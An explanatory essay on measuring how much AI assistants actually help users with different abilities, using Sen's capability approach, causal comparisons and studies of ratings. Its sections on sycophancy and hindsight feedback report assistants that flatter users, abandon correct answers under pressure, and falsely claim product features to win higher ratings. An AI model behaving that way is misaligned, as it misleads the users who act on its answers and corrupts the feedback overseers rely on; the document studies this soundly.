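# Measuring how helpful an AI assistant is when users differ in what they can do with its answers

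## Helpfulness, outcomes and the differences between users

An AI assistant is a computer system, usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, that people consult for information, advice or help with a task. Developers publish scores as evidence that their assistants are helpful, but those scores mostly measure the answers. How much an answer helps also depends on how well the person reads, which languages they know, whether a disability affects how they use a screen, what they already know about the subject and how practised they are with AI. A clear and correct explanation of how to appeal against a parking fine can save one driver money but does nothing for another who cannot manage the written appeal. Measuring helpfulness for different users therefore means finding out what happens to them after they use the assistant and comparing that with what would have happened without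 it.

### How developers measure helpfulness

The simplest measure is a rating, a person's judgement of an answer or a conversation. It may be a score, such as four stars out of five, or a choice between two answers to the same request. Public leaderboards rank assistants using large numbers of these choices. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it needs no user. A model's result on it is an AI-alone score, which measures how well the model does when it has all the relevant information and no human user in between. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments on people who use AI, benchmarks and leaderboards give no assurance about how a system performs for different groups of users.

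Developers also use pairwise choices to train the assistant. Annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual form, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal numbers mean an even chance and a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher numbers. In this basic form, an answer gets the same number whoever reads it, and annotators usually choose before anybody has acted on the advice.

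### Benefit as a difference between two outcomes

An outcome is what happens for the user after the exchange: a correct decision, a finished task, knowledge that the user still has a month later, income. Write Y(with) for a person's outcome with the assistant and Y(without) for the outcome the same person would have had without it. The benefit to that person is

benefit = Y(with) − Y(without).

If a driver would have paid a fine of 60 pounds but wins an appeal with the assistant's help, the benefit is 60 pounds. The benefit can also be negative, as when a driver appeals on mistaken advice, loses, and forfeits the discount for early payment, ending up worse off than if they had not asked. Many researchers call this benefit "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines* describes the term as problematic because it presupposes an improvement and because organisations use it differently. For example,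 the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for the help that AI gives to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for changes between successive model versions.

Measuring how much an assistant helps someone also requires specifying what they would do without it. The statistician Paul Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The alternative to an assistant might be a search engine, a well-informed friend or giving up, and how much the assistant benefits the same person depends on which of these it is compared with.

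Nobody can observe how much an assistant benefits one person, because that means comparing the outcome with help to the outcome without it, and only one of them happens. If a driver consulted the assistant about a fine, we can't see what would have happened had they not. Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Testing the same person first without the assistant and then with it solves the problem only if the outcome without help does not depend on when it is measured and the first attempt does not affect the second. The second assumption usually fails for people, because they learn something from struggling with a question.

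Researchers can instead estimate the average benefit in a group by giving the assistant to a random subset of people and subtracting the mean outcome of those without it from the mean outcome of those with it. But the average doesn't show how many people the assistant helped or harmed. Suppose that four in ten drivers win their appeals without an assistant and six in ten win with one. These figures would be the same whether, for every ten drivers, the assistant turned two losses into wins and harmed no one, or turned six losses into wins and four wins into losses. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of individual effects and the probability that a treatment harms cannot be known without seeing both outcomes for the same person.

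Splitting the average by group recovers some of this. One can estimate the average benefit for drivers with limited English and for those who are fluent, then subtract one from the other. Statisticians call this difference an interaction effect. It shows which group the assistant helps more, but not by itself why, since the two groups may also differ in income, free time or experience with officials.

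### Sen's capability approach

The idea that the same resource helps some people more than others has a developed theory behind it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced that theory in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Sen asked what a society that cares about equality should try to equalise. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed "primary goods", things any rational person would want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Utilitarians focused on happiness or satisfied desires.

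Sen tested two measures, a count of goods and a measure of happiness, on the case of a person with a physical disability. If this person has the same income as everyone else, a count of goods shows no disadvantage, although the person can do less with the money. If the person is also cheerful by nature and as content as anyone, a measure of happiness shows no disadvantage either, although the person still cannot get around. Sen argued that both measures leave out what the person is able to do.

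The standard illustration is a bicycle, which Sen used in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983). The bicycle is a commodity with a characteristic, transportation. That characteristic gives its owner the capability to move about in a certain way, which may in turn give the owner pleasure. Sen identified the standard of living with the capability. Owning a bicycle is a poor measure of living standard for someone who cannot ride it, and pleasure is a mental reaction that varies with temperament.

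A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, while a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference with Gandhi, who when fasting was as poorly nourished as a famine victim but had the option of eating.

Conversion factors affect how far a person can turn a resource into a capability. Sen's 2005 list has four sources of variation: differences between people's bodies and minds, resources outside the person such as public health care, the physical and social surroundings, and a person's position relative to others. Later writers usually group conversion factors as personal, social or environmental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) applies these groups to the bicycle. The owner's fitness and ability to ride are personal factors, whether custom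 allows women to cycle is a social factor, and the quality of the roads is an environmental factor.

When Sen's framework is applied to AI, the answer is the resource, and its accuracy and clarity are its characteristics. Conversion is the user's work of asking, understanding, checking, choosing and acting to turn the answer into an outcome. A conversion factor is any feature of the person, the tool or the setting that makes this easier or harder. The usual measures of helpfulness miss the most important of Sen's four steps, which is what the person manages to do with the resource. Benchmarks assess characteristics, which come before that step, and ratings record something close to a mental reaction, which comes after it.

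AI-alone scores and user satisfaction still have some value. Sen granted that an index of goods might serve quite well if people were very similar. By the same reasoning, an AI-alone score would be a fair guide to benefit if all users could put the answers to use equally well. Sen also did not dismiss satisfaction entirely.

Measuring what users do (their functioning) can hide differences in what they are able to do (their capability). One driver might understand the advice but decide that 60 pounds is not worth an afternoon of paperwork, while another wants to appeal but cannot write the letter. Neither appeals, so a study that counts appeals would record the same outcome for both, although only the first had a real choice.

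### What designers assume about users

Sen was writing about justice, so his theory needs some adapting before a developer can use it to check a tool. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) adapt it by asking which conversion factors a tool's designers assume its users have. Their main case is a health-risk algorithm widely used in US hospitals, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. This is reasonable for people with insurance and a nearby clinic, who spend more when they are sicker. But people without access to care spend little however ill they are, and the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Its spending predictions were accurate for both groups, so checking those alone would not have revealed the mistaken assumption about access.

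Ratti and Graves also work through an invented case in which a company sends nutritious meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to choose recipients from their medical records. If the designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave oven, they fail people in insecure housing. If they discard messy scanned records because clean ones are easier to process, they may lose patients from poorly served areas. Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit in which developers document how they built the tool, software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists review these with the developers. The audit is designed to find assumptions, and the paper does not test whether users of an audited tool end up better off. In both cases, the tool makes a decision about patients who never consult it, whereas an assistant's assumptions are in the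 answers it gives users, for example that they have a printer, a quiet hour or a family doctor.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, come closer to measurement. CARE stands for Capability Approach for Reproductive Equity, and it is a framework for evaluating tools that answer questions about sexual and reproductive health. It runs through Sen's chain in both directions. Designers start from the wellbeing they want to support and work back to the capabilities, conversion factors and resources it requires. Evaluators start from the tool and work forward to what its users can do. At each point CARE puts a question about the user beside the usual question about the system:

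| What a standard evaluation checks | What CARE asks in addition |
|---|---|
| The system shows its reasoning or sources | Can the user verify and compare those sources? |
| The answer offers next steps | Does the user understand enough to act on them? |
| The user can steer or leave the conversation | Can the user still choose among sources and reject them? |
| The user completes the task | What can the user now know, decide, feel and do? |

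Twelve people took part in the trial of the framework. Each researched one question, such as whether birth control causes depression, using three tools: Google Search, a chatbot called Layla's Got You that returns fixed replies to keywords, and ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024 that newer models have long outperformed. Participants used each tool for up to ten minutes and then judged it against the relevant capabilities. The researchers also coded the transcripts.

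The central finding is that the same feature helped some participants and hindered others. The chatbot Layla's Got You tended to send people to a clinician. One participant saw this as a reason to trust it. Another, who was assigned the same question, pointed out that the advice is no use in the middle of sex and said they would have gone to a different site. The chatbot's replies are fixed, so the difference probably came more from the users and the situations they had in mind than from the text.

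Zhong and colleagues give more weight to a second contrast, between two people who asked ChatGPT the depression question. One had used it for health queries before and said, "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it". The other, who rated their own familiarity with AI at one out of five, wanted to check the sources. Zhong and colleagues describe this as one response with opposite results, but the two participants probably read different responses, because the sceptical one had asked ChatGPT for statistics and received citations.

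The study had three people per question, and its participants were mostly highly educated, so it can show that effects run in opposite directions but not how often. It also had no condition in which people went without a tool, so it does not measure benefit in the sense of Y(with) − Y(without). The claim that all three tools would pass conventional usability tests is hard to believe for Layla's Got You, because its repeated replies led several participants to give up.

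### Three causes of unequal benefit

An invented case can state what would happen to each person both with and without the assistant's answer, which no real study can. Suppose two drivers each receive a fine of 60 pounds and ask an assistant whether they can contest it. The assistant tells both, in the same words, that the road sign was hidden and that they should send the council a photograph and a short letter within two weeks. Both find the answer clear and kind, and rate it five out of five. The first driver, who had been about to pay, sends the letter and wins, for a benefit of 60 pounds. The second has trouble writing formal English, puts the letter off and eventually pays, as would have happened without the answer, so the benefit is zero. The average rating is five and the average benefit is 30 pounds, although neither driver gained that amount. Both ratings were honest, but the drivers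 gave them before the step where their outcomes diverged, which was writing and sending the letter.

The inequality here comes from conversion, meaning that people use the same answer differently. Two other causes can produce the same inequality, and they need different remedies.

The assistant may answer people differently. A question in Spanish may get a worse answer than its English equivalent, or an assistant with a memory of past conversations may adapt to what it has stored. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) treats personalisation as the first obstacle to learning from usage data, because different users see different content, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the user. Zhong and colleagues guarded against personalisation by having participants sign out of ChatGPT and Google and browse in incognito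 mode. The assistant is the source of a difference if it gives unequal answers to equivalent requests. If one user leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, the difference arises in conversion, although a better assistant might have asked for the missing fact.

Users also differ in how well they would do without the assistant. A third driver gets the same advice and wins the appeal, but his sister is a lawyer and would have won it for him anyway. The advice brings him no benefit, even though neither he nor the assistant made a mistake. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports similar patterns in several lines of work. AI systems that write up medical notes save time mainly for doctors who had been slow at paperwork. In a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average. Most of the gain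 was among less experienced and less skilled workers, while the quality of the most experienced agents' work occasionally fell. These results are consistent with the third cause but do not isolate it, since novices may also follow an assistant's suggestions more readily than experts do.

A little algebra keeps the causes apart. Take two groups. Let a₁ and a₂ be the ways in which the assistant answers each, let C₁(a) be the average outcome that group 1 reaches when the assistant answers in way a, and let N₁ be that group's average outcome without the assistant; C₂ and N₂ are the same for group 2. The benefit to group 1 is C₁(a₁) − N₁, and the difference in benefit between the groups is

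[C₁(a₁) − C₁(a₂)] + [C₁(a₂) − C₂(a₂)] + [N₂ − N₁].

The first bracket is the effect of unequal answers, the second of unequal conversion and the third of unequal alternatives. (One could equally compare the answers by what group 2 makes of them, and the first two brackets would then come out somewhat differently.)

Suppose 70 per cent of fluent drivers win their appeals with the assistant and 50 per cent win without it, while for drivers with limited English the figures are 40 per cent with it and 10 per cent without. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the fluent drivers would have won with the answers the other group got. The brackets are then 10, 20 and −40 percentage points, which add up to −10. The drivers with limited English gain more from the assistant, 30 points against 20, even though it gives them worse answers and they have more trouble using the answers they get. They gain more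 because so few of them win without the assistant, but even with it they lose most of their appeals.

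## Checking what ratings and preference data can show

Measuring helpfulness would be much easier if ratings tracked how much users benefit, because ratings cost little to collect and leaderboards and reward models already depend on them. In the invented case of the two drivers, the ratings were equal even though the benefits differed. How much this problem affects real ratings depends on who gives them, what the raters can see, when they answer, and whether different groups use the scale in the same way.

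### Who gives the ratings

Suppose confident readers cast 90 per cent of the votes on two assistants and prefer the first by 70 to 30, while people who read with difficulty cast the other 10 per cent and prefer the second by 80 to 20. The first assistant wins with 65 per cent of the vote. If each group made up half of users and cast half of the votes, the first assistant would get 45 per cent and lose. An analyst can reweight the votes to match each group's share of users, but only if the data include each voter's reading level and enough votes from people who read with difficulty.

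Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can vote, and its leaderboard is commonly used to compare language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor types a request, the site shows answers from two unnamed models, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, which keeps a model's reputation from influencing the judgement. But voters select themselves, and people who find it hard to write a request or compare two long answers have little reason to take part.

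Less is public about the paid annotators whose choices train assistants. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but who these people are is still an open question, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) likewise notes that there is limited information about who annotates most of the datasets used to train reward models. It also reports that reward models are biased against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Without knowing who the annotators were, nobody can tell how much of that bias came from them.

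*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annotators were largely white crowd workers, and that OpenAI, when training GPT-3, selected annotators who agreed with each other at a high rate (76 per cent). Selecting for agreement gives cleaner data, but it may also remove annotators whose different needs would have shown up as disagreement.

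Academic papers don't report much more about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of research on language technology from 2018 to 2025, found that authors substantially underreport annotators' social and demographic background, pay and training. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 benchmark papers that involved human annotators, and 17 of them gave no demographic information. Three mentioned education. One used college students, another used people with master's degrees, and the third used people with a PhD or higher. Those annotators worked on exam-style questions, for which a degree is a sensible requirement, so they are weak evidence of who supplies preference data. But studies of ordinary users can also draw mostly on people with degrees. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), an experiment on chatbots that borrow the speech of minority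 groups, more than 70 per cent of each of two samples had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 10 of the 985 participants had not finished high school.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) shows that better sampling is possible. For its evaluation, HUMAINE, 23,404 people were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers filled 22 strata defined by country (the UK or the US), age, ethnicity and political affiliation, so they can check whether, say, people over 55 rank assistants differently from people under 35. The strata do not include education, first language or disability. Figures on disability are the scarcest, and even the reporting standard that *Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends for every annotation task, which includes language proficiency and expertise, does not mention disability.

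### What raters can see

A more representative panel would still judge only what appears in the conversation. Raters can see the assistant's tone, but they usually can't tell whether it would abandon a correct answer if someone argued with it, unless they already know the answer and challenge it themselves.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both kinds of quality in the same assistants. They studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. They tested four personas of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Three were created with standing instructions, and the baseline had no such instructions. The "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and criticised gently.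 The "hard-sycophantic" persona agreed even at the expense of the facts.

All four personas scored 53 or 54 per cent on general knowledge questions when no user pushed for an answer. Naveed and Fain then ran a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the personas' results differed. They also ran two studies with people. In one, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with a persona assigned at random. In the other, 198 participants each wrote two emails without help, got feedback on them from their persona at least twice, and revised them. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had given the feedback.

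| Persona | Final accuracy under pressure | Discussions that left the user less confident | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

Participants in the policy discussions rated the objective persona lowest, giving it an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26) and found it less respectful than any of the others. The two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these ratings, even though the hard-sycophantic persona's final answers were correct on fewer than one question in ten when a user pressed it.

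This does not show that people prefer falsehood, because the accuracy and the ratings come from different tasks. Participants rated the personas on policy questions, which had no correct answer for a persona to abandon, so they never saw the difference in reliability. The instructions also changed both what the personas said and how they said it, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the persona expressed it. The safer conclusion is that the ratings did not reflect the very large difference in reliability. Satisfaction ratings also cannot show whether the objective persona did its users good, since losing some confidence on a contested question might be a harm or a proper result of good discussion.

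Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final writing quality, but this does not show that quality was equal. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the objective persona against the baseline runs from −0.13 to +0.18 points, and the average gain across all participants was only 0.30, so an advantage of more than half that gain could have gone undetected. Every participant also had an assistant, so part of the gain may have come from revising alone.

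### When raters answer

Raters often cannot see the consequences that matter because they have not happened yet. Annotators and leaderboard voters give their ratings when the conversation ends, and a model that judges success from conversation logs also has no record of what happens afterward. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when the rating comes after the consequences.

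Their main setting is an online shop. A shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see every product's features. Liang and colleagues score the result as "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so the best possible score is 1.

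Suppose none of the televisions has 8K and the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest one does. A shopper who is 90 per cent convinced expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and leaves happy, but the true utility is −1. With an honest assistant, the same shopper would have bought nothing, for a utility of 0. If the shopper rates the conversation on the spot, the lie gets a higher rating than the honest answer, and training on such ratings teaches the assistant to lie.

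Hindsight simulation collects the feedback differently:

1. A shopper asks the assistant about the products. In training, the shopper is a language model, Llama-3.1-70B.
2. The shopper picks a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K. It works from the facts about the product and does not see what the assistant said.
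4. The shopper learns the outcome and only then compares this experience with another one and picks the better.
5. The developers train the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

Ordinary training collects the comparison right after the purchase. The hindsight version works because step 3 keeps the simulated outcome separate from what the assistant says. An assistant can raise a shopper's expectations by exaggerating, but it cannot change that outcome.

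Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of shop or service and trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Under ordinary training, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

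| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were practically the same, and choosing on those ratings alone would have slightly favoured the worse assistant. Shoppers who used that assistant did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing, and their immediate satisfaction had no significant correlation with true utility.

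The shop makes this about as clear as it could be, because the researchers assigned the requirement, one fact decided whether a purchase was good, and that fact came out within minutes. An answer about a career or a chronic illness may take years to prove right or wrong. The simulated shoppers also all understood the answer and acted on it. To show unequal conversion, the simulation would need shoppers who misread the answer or never get round to buying, but it is hard to make a language model fail in the ways that real people do.

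### Misjudging the time saved

In hindsight, people know how things turned out, but not how they would have turned out without the assistant, so they can still misjudge how much it helped.

The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The study used 246 real tasks, which 16 programmers listed from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

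The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The programmers reported the time for each task themselves, and screen recordings provided further data. So they may have known quite well how long each task took and still got the comparison wrong, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

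METR (2026) did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI among programmers who had also been in the first study, and 4 per cent less among new recruits, with both confidence intervals including zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everybody the same task and assigning the model at random. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight,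 a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it measures the advantage of one model over the other.

It is less clear whether programmers still overestimate their gains, and by how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR knows of only one study, the trial with 16 programmers, that collected both estimates and experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

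There is much more data on small everyday tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 participants. The tasks included naming Olympic medallists and adding 27 and 56. In the second experiment, one group predicted how long such tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, which was not significantly different from zero. Their predictions for working without AI were accurate (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they predicted 43 seconds with AI, and the actual time was 86. Just writing the request took 49 seconds on average. On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

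These are forecasts, so they reflect what people expect of an assistant more than how they rate help they have just received. But using the assistant did not correct the mistake. In Yu and colleagues' third experiment, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did them alone, and then everyone chose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, against 27.7 per cent for the others, and were more likely to believe it was faster.

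Completion times also don't measure how much mental effort a task felt like, which only the people doing it can report. In the second experiment, people who worked with AI reported less mental effort than people who worked alone, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale, though the AI group had expected a larger reduction.

### Whether groups use the scale alike

If everyone overestimated their gains by the same amount, self-reports would still show which groups gain most. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that the time workers say AI saves them rises steeply with education. Graduates may save more time, but they may also be more inclined to credit AI with saving it, and we can't tell these explanations apart from a survey of this kind.

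Errors in self-reported performance seem to vary between groups. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study from Aalto University in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. A comparison based on self-reports would then overstate their lead over novices.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for preferences. Fifty people who handle email at work compared pairs of emails and chose the one they would rather have AI draft a reply to. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort the reply would take and hardly at all on its urgency, yet when asked what mattered most, they ranked urgency first. Among participants uncomfortable with AI, the reasons they gave ran roughly opposite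 to their choices (a correlation of −0.55). Among comfortable participants, there was almost no relation (0.09). All the uncomfortable participants ranked urgency first, so that group was probably very small.

Two people can have the same experience but rate it differently because one is a harsher marker. Survey researchers call this a reporting difference. People's standards also change over time. Many of the models on Chatbot Arena are fixed versions, so if people judge the same model more harshly as the months pass, after adjusting for its opponents, the judges have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* concludes that this happened.

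Comparing changes in ratings only partly corrects for differences in how groups rate. If a group's average rating is c + s × b, where b is the benefit, c is how generous the group is, and s is how far its ratings move for each unit of benefit, then comparing two assistants within the group cancels c but not s. For example, if a new assistant brings each of two groups 2 more units of benefit than the old one, and s is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, ratings rise by 2 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, so an equal improvement looks unequal. Pairwise choices don't use a rating scale, but they give the same weight to someone who hardly cares as to someone whose tenancy depends on the answer.

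Adaptive preferences are a more fundamental problem for ratings than harsh or generous marking. People who have long had little often come to want little, and are then content with it. This is partly why Sen distrusted happiness as a measure of how well someone is doing. A user who has only seen official websites in a foreign language may be delighted with a clumsy translation that gets half the procedure across. Another user, accustomed to good advice in her own language, would give the same translation two stars. Both are sincere, but a developer who treated the first user's delight as a measure of benefit would conclude that the worst-served users need no improvement.

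Survey researchers correct for differences in standards with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people that every respondent rates on the same scale as their own experience. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate them reveal differences in standards. For example, two drivers might rate how much an assistant helped them with a parking fine, then rate the help in three stories about invented drivers. In the first story, the assistant only names the office to write to. In the second, it drafts a letter that the driver has to correct twice. In the third, it drafts a letter that the driver sends unchanged to win the appeal.

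| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Help in their own case | 3 | 4 |
| Story 1: name of the office only | 1 | 2 |
| Story 2: letter needing two corrections | 2 | 4 |
| Story 3: letter ready to send, appeal won | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected position (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |

The second driver got more help according to the raw ratings, 4 against the first driver's 3. The correction replaces each driver's rating with its position among the ratings that driver gave the three stories. A rating below story 1 becomes 1, a rating equal to story 1 becomes 2, a rating between stories 1 and 2 becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for a rating above story 3. The first driver's 3 falls between the second and third stories, so it becomes 5. The second driver's 4 equals the rating for the second story, so it stays 4. The first driver now scores higher because the correction accounts for the second driver's habit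 of rating everything generously.

The correction assumes that respondents apply the same standards to the stories as to themselves, and that they all understand the stories in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for the groups that matter here, because someone who struggles with a written answer may also struggle with a written story. Reading the stories aloud or testing the translations beforehand would help. The method can detect adaptive preferences in people whose standards are low for everyone, but it misses anyone who would call the clumsy letter poor service for others but good enough for someone like them. It also gives only an order, so it cannot show how much either driver gained, and it supplies no facts that the driver lacked when rating.

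### What users know best

Despite these problems, outcome measures can't fully replace ratings, because someone has to say what counts as a good outcome, and often only the user can. The driver who chose not to spend an afternoon on paperwork would count as a failure in any tally of appeals, but if asked, he might say that the assistant had helped him decide.

Helpfulness also includes how an assistant treats people. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a game in which they and an AI partner caught moving targets for a shared score. The partners were simple planning programs, not chatbots. One ignored what the human was trying to do and maximised its own points. When targets were scarce, teams with this partner had the highest average score, but people preferred it in only 20 per cent of pairings. Another partner, designed to be more considerate,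 led to almost the same team score, and people preferred it in 65 per cent. Neither the human's score nor the AI's predicted these choices well. People disliked partners that took targets they were already chasing and favoured partners that let them contribute about equally. Someone looking only at the scores would have picked the partner that people least wanted to play with. A chatbot that takes over a letter the user wanted to write could fail in a similar way, and ratings would be an easy way to detect this.

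This supports asking users about their experience, but it does not show that one preference can stand for everything they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it cannot. The paper criticizes a model of choice in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected value to the person and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the formula that developers use to fit reward models. The model allows for random mistakes, but the paper objects that people's mistakes are often systematic, for example when how a choice is framed changes the decision. Fitting U to such choices treats the mistakes as part of what the person values.

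They also doubt that there is always a single U. A person may value both candour and kindness in an answer but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. On their account, people construct preferences from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, and the result depends on the context. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using two sets of annotations. When they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of what developers average as human preference is therefore noise that averaging does not remove.

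Tan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake to help negotiate those standards. They describe their paper as a broad critical review and do not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis. They make a strong case against treating a click on the better of two answers as a full statement of what someone values. Their case against asking people what they want is much weaker, and their own proposal requires asking. Researchers who set the standards without users would also face a charge of paternalism.

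This is a reason to split the work in a study between the user and the researcher. The user can state a goal before the assistant has a chance to influence it, and afterwards report on effort and respect, while the researcher checks the outcome. If a driver says beforehand that she wants a fine cancelled, the researcher can check the council's records to see whether it was, and her five-star rating can then count as evidence of how the assistant treated her.

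## Finding the step at which benefit is lost

A researcher who checks the council's records can see that a driver's fine still stands, but not why the assistant failed to help. The driver may never have thought to ask about an appeal. She may not have mentioned that a tree hid the sign, or she may have received bad advice, or received good advice and never posted the letter. These failures need different fixes, and some may be more common in one group of users than in another. Researchers can tell them apart by splitting the process into steps and scoring each one.

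### Scoring an exchange step by step

| Step | What to record | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to ask | The user's goal, stated before the conversation, and the first message | A driver who wants to contest a fine asks only how to pay it |
| Supplying the facts | Which facts on an expert's list of decisive ones the user mentions, and which the assistant asks for | The driver never mentions the tree |
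| Receiving a sound answer | An expert's verdict on the answer, first on the facts the user gave and then on all the facts | The assistant gives the wrong deadline |
| Understanding it | The user's account of the advice in their own words | The driver thinks the letter goes to the police |
| Picking the right part | Which of the assistant's suggestions the user adopts | The driver bases the appeal on the weakest of five arguments |
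| Acting | What the user does afterwards, from records where they exist | The letter stays in a drawer |

If users must pass every step to succeed, the share who succeed is the product of the steps' pass rates, where each rate is measured only among users who passed all the earlier steps. For example, if there are six steps and each has a pass rate of 90 per cent, 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of users succeed.

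Two groups can have the same success rate for different reasons. Suppose half of the drivers with limited English supply the decisive facts, and 90 per cent of those win their appeals. Among fluent drivers, 90 per cent supply the facts and half of those win. Both groups win 45 per cent of their appeals, but an assistant that asked better questions would mostly help the drivers with limited English.

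A driver may win with an argument that the assistant never mentioned, so researchers should count successes that follow a failed step separately. The rates for later steps cover only the people who reached them. If only the most capable drivers with limited English supply the facts, drivers with limited English as a group will seem better at the later steps than they are. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same sound answer and scoring only what happens next.

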